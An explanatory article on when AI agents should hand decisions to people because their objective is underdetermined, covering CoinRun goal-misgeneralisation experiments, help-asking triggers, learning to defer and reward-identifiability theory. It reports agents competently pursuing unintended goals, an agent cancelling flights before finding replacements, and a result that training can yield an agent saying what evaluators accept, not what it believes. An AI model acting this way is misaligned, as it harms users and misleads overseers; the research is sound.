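# Teaching agents to defer to humans when the objective is underdetermined

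## Agents, objectives and handing a decision to a person

An AI agent is a program that takes actions to achieve an objective, such as finishing a game level, freeing disk space or booking a flight. People convey the objective by rewarding the behaviour they want during training, by giving instructions in words, or often by both. They tend to convey it incompletely, so the training examples and instructions may fit several objectives that call for the same action in every case so far but different actions in the next one. The agent can then guess, or it can hand the decision to a person, which researchers call deferral. It is hard to train an agent to defer when its objective is unclear without also making it defer every time something looks odd.

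### States, actions and rewards

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward. A *state* is the situation the agent faces at a given moment, and an *action* is something it can do there. A *policy* is the agent's rule for assigning an action to each state, or a probability to each available action. The *reward function* assigns a number to each step. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) write it as R(s, a, s′), the reward for taking action a in state s and landing in state s′, and they use "reward function" and "goal" to mean the same thing. An *episode* is one complete run. The *return* is the sum of an episode's rewards, usually with later ones counting for a little less, and training adjusts the policy until the expected return is high.

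*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) uses a maze task that has all of these parts. Each episode puts the agent in a newly generated 8-by-8 maze with one goal object, such as a red cross. The agent receives a picture of the maze and can move up, down, left or right. Reaching the object gives a reward of +1 and ends the episode. Every other step gives a reward of −0.1, and the episode ends after 200 steps if the agent hasn't reached the object.

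Language agents, which are large language models with access to tools such as email or a file system, loosely fit the same scheme. The state is the conversation plus everything the tools have returned, and an action is a message or a tool call. The objective is usually a sentence, with no reward function.

### When an objective is underdetermined

Suppose an agent is trained to free disk space. During training, every old file happened to be unused and every recent file was in daily use. Its trainers rewarded it for deleting the old files and keeping the recent ones. Now it meets an old file that somebody opens every morning. The agent has seen plenty of old files and plenty of files in daily use, so neither property is new to it. But "delete old files" and "delete unused files" both match its training perfectly, and only the first objective calls for deleting this file.

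An agent's *candidate objectives* are the objectives consistent with everything people have shown or told it. The objective is *underdetermined* in a state if at least two candidates recommend different actions in that state.

Suppose the objective is "delete old files" with probability 0.7 and "delete unused files" with probability 0.3. Deleting an old file that is used daily gives a reward of +1 under the first objective and −20 under the second. Leaving it gives 0 under both, and asking a person reduces the reward by 0.5. Although the owner probably wants the file deleted, deleting it has an expected reward of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−20) = −5.3, which is worse than leaving it.

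The definition covers one state at a time because two candidate objectives can require different actions for one file and the same action for the next. If both favour deleting an old, unused file, the agent can delete it without finding out which objective its owner had in mind. The definition also ignores differences between objectives that don't affect which action is best. For example, doubling every reward produces a different reward function with the same best policy. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) adopts a distinction from earlier work on inferring rewards between this harmless indeterminacy and a more serious kind, in which two reward functions both explain the behaviour so far but lead to different behaviour in other situations. An agent has reason to involve a person only when the indeterminacy is of the serious kind.

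The word "fit" is a bigger problem because, read strictly, it admits too many reward functions. For any finite training record, somebody can write a reward function that matches the record and recommends any action in the next state ("delete old files, except this one"). Every new state would then count as underdetermined, and the agent would never act. A usable definition has to restrict the candidates to a plausible set or weight them, as the 0.7 and 0.3 do. Which states count as underdetermined then depends largely on how the designers pick the set.

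In another respect the strict reading is too demanding, because training is never exact. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider training in which only a small share of levels distinguish a proxy goal from the true one. They prove that if this share is no larger than the margin by which training may fall short of the optimum, a policy that always pursues the proxy can still count as near-optimal. So if only a handful of the thousands of training examples contain old files in daily use, the storage agent might still learn to delete by age.

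Natural-language instructions raise the same problem. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) defines a request as underspecified when its wording and the available context do not together determine which sequence of actions the user wants. The paper distinguishes this from linguistic ambiguity, because the same sentence can be clear in one context and underspecified in another. In one of its examples, a user tells an agent to "handle" a request and the agent pays overdue tickets, although rejecting the request or just telling the user about it would have fitted the instruction equally well.

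An objective can also be underdetermined without the agent being able to tell. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in question answering in *What Is a Clarification?*. "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" has two correct answers, Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A language model that knows only the later film has just one answer to give, though the question is still ambiguous. World ambiguity is the paper's term for the number of correct answers to a question, and model ambiguity is its term for the number that a given model can produce. Similarly, an agent that holds only one candidate objective finds no disagreement and goes ahead, even if the objective is underdetermined.

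More feedback does not always determine which objective an agent learns. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that answers questions, including some about facts its trainers cannot observe. An honest agent, which reports what it believes, earns the same reward as one that says what the evaluators would mark as true, as long as the evaluators are right. The paper proves that no training strategy based on feedback on behaviour alone is guaranteed to produce the honest agent, even if all the feedback in training is correct.

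### Three kinds of doubt

Plenty of hesitation has nothing to do with the objective. The input may be unfamiliar, or the agent may know the goal and doubt its way of getting there. Four files separate the cases:

| File | Familiar? | "Delete old files" | "Delete unused files" | What is in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, unused, common format | Yes | Delete | Delete | Nothing |
| Old, unused, unknown format | No | Delete | Delete | What kind of file it is |
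| Old, unused, locked | Yes | Delete | Delete | How to delete it |
| Old, in daily use, common format | Yes, feature by feature | Delete | Leave | Which objective the owner has |

An agent's *trigger* is the quantity it computes in each state to decide whether to defer. Two obvious choices are *novelty*, which is how much the current input differs from the training inputs, and *action confidence*, which is how sure the agent is that its chosen action serves the objective it assumes. The file in an unknown format scores high on novelty, even though both candidate objectives favor deleting it. The file in daily use scores low on novelty, and action confidence may not help either, because an agent that has settled on "delete old files" will be sure that deleting an old file is right.

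Real cases are less tidy than the table. A file in an unknown format might turn out to be a backup, which would make "never delete backups" a possible objective that nobody had considered. Unfamiliarity can be a reason to look for more objectives, but it is different from having two that conflict.

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, uses a shopping agent to illustrate the difference between the last two rows. The agent may report low confidence because many similar products match the request, in which case it should proceed carefully, or because the user said "find me a shirt" without giving a colour or size, in which case it should ask. A single confidence score cannot distinguish these cases, so Matsnev has the agent report one score for the action and another for whether the request is complete.

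The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) recommends different responses to different sources of uncertainty. An agent should ask for clarification when an instruction has several valid readings, and look up the answer or defer when it lacks a fact. The survey classes the first case as aleatoric uncertainty (noise or ambiguity in the task itself) and the second as epistemic uncertainty (the model's own ignorance). These categories fit agents awkwardly. Aleatoric uncertainty is supposed to be irreducible, yet an agent can remove it by asking the user one question. Matsnev also reports an argument by Kirchhof and colleagues that the same uncertainty falls under either category depending on how the modeller sets up the problem.

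### Deferral, clarification and abstention

An agent that decides not to act on its own judgement has several options. In *deferral* it hands the present decision to a person, who chooses the action. The storage agent passes the file to its owner, who deletes or keeps it. In *clarification* the agent asks a question ("Should I keep old files that are in use?") and then chooses the action itself. In *abstention* it declines to act and nobody else takes the decision, so the file stays where it is.

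Usage varies a good deal between papers. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts both an explicit refusal and a request for clarification as abstention, but not a silent halt halfway through. It also describes agents that cancel a flight and only then find and report that no replacement exists. Reporting the problem does not restore the reservation, so all three options have to come before the action.

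Abstention has the older theory. Geifman and El-Yaniv, in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), describe a classifier that may decline to answer as a pair of functions. One, f, gives the answer. The other, g, returns 1 if the system should answer and 0 if it should not. *Coverage* is the average of g(x), the share of inputs the system answers. *Selective risk* is the average loss on those inputs alone:

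selective risk = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / E[g(x)]

Here ℓ is the loss, for instance 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. For an agent, coverage is the share of decisions it takes itself. If the storage agent decides 900 of 1,000 files and gets 18 of them wrong, its coverage is 90% and its selective risk is 2%. Handing over more files could lower the risk but would also lower coverage, so researchers plot the two against each other as a risk–coverage curve. A file that the agent settles after asking a question still counts towards coverage, because the agent made the choice and any mistake is its own.

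Neither number reflects what happens to the other 100 files. Madras and colleagues addressed that in *Predict Responsibly* (2017), which introduced the term "learning to defer". Their model either predicts or outputs PASS, and after a PASS an outside decision-maker decides. Training minimises the loss of the whole system, including the human decisions. According to *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), learning to defer differs from plain abstention in that it usually falls back on a human expert and explicitly models that expert's performance. This matters for the storage agent because handing over the old file helps a good deal if the owner knows what it is for, but very little if the owner would click "delete" without looking.

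### CoinRun

Experiments on underdetermined objectives need a setting that deliberately leaves the objective open. The standard one is CoinRun, a simple platform game that Cobbe and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The agent starts at the far left of a level and a single coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between. The episode ends when the agent touches an obstacle, collects the coin or reaches 1,000 steps. Only the coin earns a reward. A program generates each level from a numerical seed, so an agent can train on as many different levels as it needs and cannot succeed by memorising moves.

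In 2022 Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, where "get the coin" and "go right" earn identical rewards, and then tested them with the coin placed at random. The agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin on the way. The researchers called this *goal misgeneralisation*, which means competently pursuing, in new situations, an objective that matched the intended one only in training. It differs from an ordinary failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. It also differs from underdetermination, in which the evidence fits more than one objective but the agent may still happen to learn the intended one.

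Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) measured how little the coin mattered to their conventionally trained agent in *CoinRun*. On 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins, the agent collected the coin 59.13% of the time, compared with 55.50% for a script that only moved and jumped to the right. The researchers think it plausible that the agent did slightly better because it avoided monsters and pits.

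A third objective, going to the end wall, also fitted the training levels. When Langosco and colleagues made that wall permeable, the agent walked through it and kept going right in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. But the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall.

Placing coins randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. A replication by Shah and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of the training levels was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. This fix depends on someone knowing in advance which two features to separate. In another of the 2022 experiments, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in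 89% of 102 runs, but nobody could say which choice was correct because nothing in its training settled whether the goal was defined by colour or shape.

Brown and Young have since shown on a larger scale that agents in this position choose consistently. They trained 108 maze agents on one or two goal objects in sequence and then offered them pairs of objects, many of them new. A single score per object predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs, although the agents had never been trained to rank objects. Shape tended to influence their choices more than colour, and goals from the first stage of training persisted after the second. Behaviour this consistent gives an observer no sign that the objective was ever underdetermined. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, used the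 same two versions of CoinRun but let the agent ask an expert for help, so the game also tested deferral.

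## Why novelty and low confidence are poor signals of an unclear objective

Trinh and colleagues tried the two usual triggers for making the CoinRun agent ask for help, low action confidence and high novelty. Both are popular partly because they can be added to a trained agent without retraining it. But neither measures whether the objective is clear, as the storage agent shows.

### Both triggers on the storage agent

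The last layer of a policy network gives each available action a raw score, which researchers call a logit. The softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities:

p(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

An action-uncertainty trigger can, for example, make the agent defer when its highest action probability falls below a threshold, or when the entropy of the distribution, H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a), exceeds a limit. Entropy is 0 when a single action has all the probability. With two actions, it peaks at 1 bit when they are equally likely.

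Suppose the storage agent has learned to delete files by age, and it encounters the old file that somebody opens every morning. It might give "delete" a probability of 0.98 and "keep" 0.02. The entropy is then about 0.14 bits, so the agent deletes the file without asking. Its probabilities reflect only the rule it learned, so the other possible objective, "delete unused files", has no influence on them. High entropy can also make the agent ask unnecessarily. If it has two identical delete commands, it may split its probability evenly between them and reach 1 bit of entropy, even when everyone wants the file deleted.

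An anomaly trigger measures how novel an input is and does not use the agent's actions. It usually measures how far the input's features (the numbers that some layer of a network computes from it, also called its latent representation) lie from the features of the training inputs. Deep SVDD, the detector in the CoinRun study, trains a network to map the training inputs into as small a sphere as possible, then scores a new input by its distance from the centre.

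The file in an unknown format lies far from the centre, so the storage agent needlessly hands it to a human. The old file in daily use is new only in its combination of features. A detector could pick that up if its features recorded the file's age, how often it is used, and how the two usually go together. But many harmless combinations are also new, such as an old spreadsheet with an unusually long name, and novelty gives no basis for ranking the old file in daily use above them.

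Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, make a similar complaint about image classifiers. A classifier's uncertainty measures how unsure it is about which known label to assign, and feature distance measures how unusual an input's features are. People use both to judge whether an input comes from a different source than the training data, although neither measures this directly. They also don't directly measure whether an agent's objective is clear.

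### Asking for help in CoinRun

Trinh and colleagues used PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train a "weak" agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. They also trained an "expert" agent on levels with randomly placed coins, to stand in for a human supervisor who knows what to do. Then they ran the weak agent on levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever its trigger fired, the expert chose the action for that one time step. Each experiment covered 1,000 level seeds, and a run scored 10 if the agent reached the coin and 0 otherwise.

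The researchers set no penalty for asking for help, because the value of a supervisor's time relative to the harm from a mistake varies so much between applications. Instead, they plotted average reward against the share of time steps on which the agent asked. One trigger is better than another if the agent earns more reward with it while asking equally often.

They started with five triggers based on the agent's action distribution. The agent asked when one of these quantities was too low:

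- the highest action probability
- the highest logit
- the probability of the action it had sampled
- the logit of the action it had sampled

The fifth trigger fired when entropy was too high.

To set the thresholds, the researchers ran the weak agent on training levels, recorded each quantity at every step and took percentiles. With the threshold at the 20th percentile of the highest probability, for example, the agent asks whenever it is less sure than it was on 80% of its training steps. On the new levels, with a threshold at the pth percentile, the agent asked on very nearly p% of steps. This match is a bad sign, because the agent would have asked more often if moving the coin had made it noticeably less sure overall.

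All five triggers beat no help, even at low rates of asking, and they didn't differ significantly from one another. But the agent timed its requests poorly, asking mostly at the right-hand wall, where the coin had been in training, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of a level. One interpretation in the study is that the agent becomes unsure only when the level fails to end as expected, after it has run past the coin. A CoinRun agent can sometimes turn back, but if a storage agent becomes unsure only after deleting the file, asking is too late to prevent the deletion.

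The researchers then trained Deep SVDD on the weak agent's training observations, once on raw images and once on features from the agent's penultimate layer, and again set thresholds by training percentiles. The version using the agent's features clearly beat the action triggers. The version using raw images beat them only narrowly, possibly because a coin takes up few pixels compared with the background, the ground and the monsters.

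An agent that asked at random, with a fixed probability at every step, did significantly better than agents using any of the action triggers and about as well as those using the observation triggers.

The expert knows how to reach the coin, so letting it take some of the steps should help almost regardless of when the agent asks. Random asking measures that benefit alone, so a trigger has to beat random asking to show that its timing helps. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests did well because they came early and in the middle of the level, when the expert could still steer the agent to the coin. The detector using the agent's features also asked throughout the level, but Trinh and colleagues found no correlation between its requests and the appearance of a coin mid-level, so its good score doesn't show that it detected the coin.

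The study, which Trinh and colleagues presented at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop, covers one game and one training algorithm, and the expert took over for only one step at a time. If the expert had kept control for longer, late requests might have been less of a problem, since one request at the wall could have brought the agent all the way back to the coin.

### A distinction the agent no longer has

Random asking did well even though much better timing was possible. The researchers showed this by training two reference policies directly on the test levels to choose, at each step, between the weak agent's action and the expert's. Both policies far outperformed every trigger, including random asking, and even outperformed the expert playing alone. They couldn't be deployed, because in practice the test situations aren't available for training, but their results show how much well-timed requests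 can help.

One reference policy took the raw image as input and called the expert on 11.4% of steps with the coin present and 0% of steps without it. The other took only the weak agent's penultimate features as input and called the expert on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it. It tended to call the expert near ledges rather than in response to the coin. Many coins in the test levels sat on ledges, so this was an effective strategy for a policy that couldn't locate the coin.

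Trinh and colleagues conclude that the weak agent's features don't represent the coin. They never needed to, because running right and staying alive had always earned the full reward. If the agent's features φ(s) are the same for a state s with a coin and an otherwise identical state without one, any trigger computed from φ(s) takes the same value in both states. Likewise, a storage agent that has learned to delete files by age doesn't need to represent the date when somebody last opened a file. If its features omit that date, no trigger computed from them can respond to it.

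The ledges complicate this a little, because a trigger may still detect something that correlates with the missing distinction. The second reference policy earned high rewards that way, but it learned the correlation from the test levels, which an ordinary trigger has no access to.

The evidence that the coin is missing from the features is also indirect, because it comes from the behaviour of a policy trained on them. The study doesn't report a direct search for the coin. *Understanding RL Vision*, a 2020 interpretability study, did find a coin detector in a CoinRun agent, along with detectors for enemies and buzzsaws, in the third of five convolutional layers. The network apparently once mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin, and its estimate of success rose from 95% to 98% for a single step. That agent had a different network and played a slightly different version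 of the game, so the comparison is loose. Still, a network might detect the coin early on and lose that information before the penultimate layer, which Trinh and colleagues used. If so, a trigger that used an earlier layer might do better.

Image classifiers lose distinctions in the same way. Li and colleagues trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the distance between features could detect pictures of dogs. The classifier had never needed to learn what separates a dog from a cat, and the method achieved an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random unfamiliar image higher than a random familiar one, so guessing would give 0.5.

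The action probabilities may not reflect the distinction even if the features contain it. *CORE* (2026) explains why this can happen in classifiers, whose last layer computes the logits as ℓ = Wz, where z is the list of features and W is a matrix of weights. Any part of z that W multiplies to zero has no effect on the logits. An unfamiliar image can therefore differ from the training images in that part and still get a confident label, and a trigger based only on the logits will miss it. Similarly, an agent's features could encode that a file is in daily use in a part that its last layer multiplies to zero.

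A detector can also fail when its input contains the relevant information. The raw CoinRun images showed the coin, yet the detector trained on them barely beat the action triggers. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that restricting a distance-based detector to the features that best separated familiar from unfamiliar images raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they had to look at the unfamiliar images to select those features, and the best selection for one set of images made detection worse on others. To build a detector that reacts to the coin rather than to a new background, the designer has to know beforehand that the coin matters.

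### Bigger models, more data and examples of the unfamiliar

Li and colleagues also tested the standard remedies and found that larger models trained on more varied data kept more distinctions. However, for the largest model they tried, they estimated that indistinguishable features still caused an error of over 5% on a hard test, and they argue that no detector can remove that error.

Another remedy is to measure how much the model has left to learn, for instance by training several networks and checking whether they disagree. Li and colleagues point out that this kind of uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulates, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. This is a problem when the objective is underdetermined. If the storage agent trained on a million more files in which every old file is unused, it would become surer of its rule without learning which rule its owner has in mind.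 Several copies of the agent could all learn to delete by age, unless something pushed them towards different rules.

Designers can also show the model examples of unfamiliar inputs and train it to flag them. Li and colleagues taught a classifier to tell keyboards from porcupines and gave it cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". It then recognised bottles and cans as something else, but not hamsters or mice, which look more like porcupines. Training a model to be unsure about a broad set of outliers also lowered its accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images, which it should have handled without help. An agent trained like this might ask about every file in a new format but delete the file in daily use without asking.

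### After the 2024 study

The moved coin remains a standard illustration of goal misgeneralisation, used for example in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). But research on asking for help has mostly turned to other kinds of change. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared triggers for asking in 19 environments and again found that asking at random worked surprisingly well. Its version of CoinRun goes from easy levels to hard ones, so it tests the agent's competence and not which goal the agent learned. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) is a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar conditions in reinforcement learning, focusing on sensor malfunctions, disturbances and slow drift. A detector could do very well on all of these and still miss a familiar coin in a new place.

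Researchers who do study goals have tended not to have agents ask for help. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead trained agents on levels chosen to expose large regret, the gap between the return an agent gets and the best return available. These agents were more robust to goal misgeneralisation than agents trained on randomly drawn levels, though the method didn't always find the policy that the theory calls for. Armstrong and colleagues let an agent keep learning on the new CoinRun levels without any reward. Brown and Young use an agent's training to try to predict how it will behave in unfamiliar environments, and they tested each of their agents in more than 250 of them. Good predictions could help developers spot problems before deployment, but the agent still wouldn't know when to stop and ask.

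### Where low confidence does help

Low confidence is a more reasonable trigger for deferring when the objective is clear but the agent may be bad at achieving it. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii et al., 2026) tested this with language agents. A small, cheap language model works through a task and passes single decisions to a larger, more expensive one when its confidence is low. The larger model takes the place of the person. Both models receive the same task description, so the uncertainty is nearly always about how to do the task rather than which task to do.

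At each step the small model first writes out its reasoning and then names an action. ReDAct computes the uncertainty from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens (words or pieces of words) in that action. The most successful measure was perplexity, which the paper defines for an action of L tokens as

U = −(1/L) Σ log p(yᵢ | everything before yᵢ)

If U exceeds a threshold, the large model reasons about the step from scratch, and its action replaces the small model's. The researchers set the threshold by recording 100 episodes of the small model running alone and choosing the value that would have produced about five handovers per episode.

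They also checked whether uncertainty tracked mistakes. A judge model labelled 2,411 steps from those episodes and marked 856 as bad, for example because the agent was going round in circles. Perplexity over the action separated bad steps from good ones with an AUROC of 0.684, compared with 0.616 for perplexity over the written reasoning. Action perplexity therefore does well above chance, but it still misses many mistakes that the agent made confidently.

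The main results come from 400 episodes of ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. The small model here is Qwen3-80B and the large one GPT-5.2:

| Who decides | Success rate | Calls to the large model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 68.3% | 0 | $9.22 |
| Small model, random handovers | 77.0% | 1,487 | $14.15 |
| Small model, handovers on high perplexity | 80.8% | 1,447 | $16.25 |
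| Large model alone | 78.3% | 9,898 | $45.21 |

The combination matched the large model's success rate with about 15% as many calls to it, at a little over a third of its cost. Handovers triggered by perplexity beat random ones, which none of the CoinRun triggers clearly did. But random handovers achieved about 70% of the improvement over the small model alone, and the remaining gap of 3.8 points is not large relative to the standard deviations of 1.1 and 2.6 points. In MiniGrid, a grid world where the agent has to fetch a key and open a door, perplexity again did better, reaching 95.0% success with fewer calls, compared with 93.0% for random handovers. The large model alone reached 99.0%, so the small model must still have made some serious mistakes without triggering a handover.

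The timing of handovers also resembles CoinRun's. In ALFWorld they came disproportionately late in an episode, after the small model had gone wrong and was getting less confident with every step. This explains why asking based on perplexity cost more than random asking for a similar number of calls, since the large model has a longer history to read in late calls. Late handovers are tolerable if the large model can still rescue the task, as it often could here. In MiniGrid some handovers also came near the start, apparently when the agent began in an awkward position.

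These results don't carry over to unclear instructions. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) found that uncertainty measures for language models work well on questions with one right answer but are nearly random on ambiguous ones. In an example from *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), an error predictor put the chance of a mistake at 73.8% because a model's answers to an ambiguous question varied. A high score like this could be a useful prompt to ask the user when the request is ambiguous, but a hard question with a single answer can produce the same score, and in that case the user may know no more than the agent. Matsnev's separate scores for the request and the action are one attempt to distinguish the two cases.

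## Finding the objectives that the training leaves open

An agent with only one candidate objective has nothing to compare it with, so a person or an algorithm first has to find the others. Research on reward inference describes which objectives a given kind of training data leaves open, and a few methods are designed to generate them.

### What behaviour reveals about a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain an expert's observed behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described the full set of reward functions for which an observed policy is optimal. The set is large and even includes the function that rewards every action equally, because every policy is optimal under it. Ng and Russell suggested favouring the reward function that most clearly separates the expert's policy from worse ones,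 but this rule adds no evidence about what the expert wants.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much freedom remains when the expert acts a little randomly and picks better actions more often. Such an expert reveals more than a perfect one, because the action probabilities indicate how much better one action is than another. But suppose an observer knows those probabilities, π(a|s), exactly. Take any function v that assigns a number to each state. Then the reward function

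f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

explains the behaviour perfectly. Here λ sets how random the expert is, γ discounts later rewards, and T(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The function v turns out to be the value the expert places on being in each state. The observer can't tell whether the expert likes an action for its immediate reward or for where it leads.

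In an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, a reward function consists of 40 numbers. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy has only 3 independent numbers per state, or 30 in total. This leaves 10 of the reward function's numbers undetermined, one for each state.

Observing experts in a second environment can resolve this ambiguity about the reward function. Cao and colleagues proved that if experts pursue the same reward function in two environments that differ enough, their policies together determine that function up to an added constant. The environments can differ in transition probabilities or in the discount factor. If they are nearly alike, though, small errors in estimating the policies can produce large errors in the inferred reward.

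### Which differences matter in a new environment

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, extended the analysis to other kinds of data and asked when the remaining freedom does any harm. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would produce, and g(R) whatever the designer wants to compute from R, such as an optimal policy. The data are sufficient if

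f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for every pair of reward functions. An objective is underdetermined when this condition fails with g(R) as the best action in the present state.

Two reward functions can fit the same data and differ in several ways:

| Difference between the two reward functions | Same best actions in training? | Same best actions in a new environment? |
|---|---|---|
| One is a positive multiple of the other | Yes | Yes |
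| One adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to every step | Yes | Yes |
| They split the reward differently among the possible next states, with the same average | Yes | Not necessarily, if the probabilities change |
| They differ only in situations that training could never reach | Yes | Not necessarily, if the agent gets there |

The second row is called potential shaping. It assigns each state a potential Φ, adds reward when the agent moves to a state with a higher potential, and subtracts reward when the agent moves back. Over a whole run, these adjustments cancel except for an amount that depends only on the starting state, so they never change which policy is best.

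The third row is less obvious. Suppose that in training an action leads to outcome A half the time and outcome B the other half. One reward function gives +1 for either outcome, and another gives +11 for A and −9 for B. Both average +1, so they lead to the same behaviour. If B then starts to occur 90% of the time, the first function still averages +1 but the second averages 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × (−9) = −7. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any state and action whose transition probabilities change, and for any average reward, some reward function fits the training data and gives that average after the change. The result covers every kind of data that could in principle be computed from the expected returns of actions. It requires rewards that vary with the next state. Cao and colleagues' reward functions don't, so their more encouraging theorem doesn't contradict it.

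CoinRun belongs in the last row. No training level had a coin in the middle, and Skalse and colleagues proved that even the exact return of every possible training episode doesn't determine the reward in situations that training can't reach. Training on more levels of the same kind therefore couldn't have settled whether the coin mattered. Skalse and colleagues suggest combining data from several environments, which fits Langosco and colleagues' finding that a few randomly placed coins helped a lot.

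Another common source of data is people's comparisons of two pieces of behaviour. If people make more mistakes when the two are close in value, the error rate shows how much better one is. Comparisons without errors show only the order, which may not be enough to choose between gambles. Most of the other sources are enough to find an optimal policy if the environment doesn't change. But all of these theorems assume unlimited data and a correct model of how people produce it.

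The ambiguity in the first row of the table is harmless under a single objective, but it matters once an agent has to weigh candidate objectives against each other. In the earlier example, the storage agent's expected reward for deleting the old file was 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−20) = −5.3. Multiplying the reward function for "delete old files" by ten doesn't change the best behaviour under that objective alone, but it raises the expected reward of deleting to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = +1, so the agent deletes the file. People's behaviour under either objective alone may not reveal the right scale, so the designer often has to assume one.

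### People who don't act on what they want

The results so far assume that the expert is good at getting what they want, or errs in a known way. An employee who never deletes old spreadsheets may value them, or may want them gone but keep putting off deleting them.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The planner contains all of the person's skill, laziness and bias. If the observer knows nothing about p, any reward function at all is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner will connect the two. Three peculiar pairs fit every policy:

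- a person with no preferences who acts this way regardless
- a person who greedily maximises immediate reward, and whose reward is for doing exactly what they do
- a person who always picks the worst action under the reverse of that reward function

Preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out these peculiar pairs of planner and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that they are among the simplest pairs that fit the person's behavior, and that a sensible account of a person is about as simple as one that reverses both the planner and the reward. Part of the argument is informal, because the complexity of an explanation depends on the programming language used to write it. Watching the person in more environments, which helped Cao and colleagues, doesn't necessarily help here.

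The observer therefore needs assumptions about people that observation alone can't supply. Some are ordinary, such as the storage agent's assumption that the owner is trying to answer correctly when it asks which files to keep. People constantly make similar assumptions about each other, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about who is being irrational. But every method for finding candidate objectives relies on some such assumption, and that assumption can be wrong.

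### Inverse reward design

Designers usually write a reward function with particular situations in mind and check that it produces good behaviour there. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assumes this. Its method treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one, and relies on it only for the environment in which the designer expected to use it.

Every path ξ through the environment has a list of features φ(ξ), such as how many grass squares it crosses. A list of weights w turns the features into a reward, w · φ(ξ). The designer intends the weights w* but writes down w̃, known as the proxy. An agent that approximately maximises the proxy in the training environment M̃ produces paths with average features φ̃. The likelihood is the probability that the designer would write this proxy:

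P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w* · φ̃)

The designer is more likely to write a proxy if the behaviour it causes in training is good according to the intended weights. The number β represents how much we trust the designer to choose a good proxy. At β = 0, the proxy carries no information about the intended weights, and at high β, the designer almost always writes one of the best available proxies.

Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability of each candidate w after seeing the proxy:

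P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior probability of the candidate. The normalising constant Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w · φ̃′) over every proxy the designer could have written, where φ̃′ is the average features each proxy would produce. Dividing by it makes the likelihoods of all possible proxies sum to 1 under each candidate.

Suppose the storage agent's designer could have written "delete old files", "delete unused files" or "delete recent files", and in training the old files were exactly the unused ones. A proxy scores 1 if it leads to the right deletions in training and 0 otherwise, and β is 2. The probability that the designer writes "delete old files" is then e² / (e² + e² + 1), or about 0.47, whether they want old files or unused files deleted. With equal priors, the two objectives are still equally likely after the agent reads "delete old files".

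A third candidate could award 10 points whatever happens. Without Z(w), its weight would be e²⁰ against e² for the others, more than 60 million times as much. But every proxy does equally well under this candidate, so the designer would have written "delete old files" with a probability of only 1/3. With equal priors, the three posteriors are about 37%, 37% and 26%. Z(w) removes the advantage a reward function would otherwise get from giving every outcome a high score.

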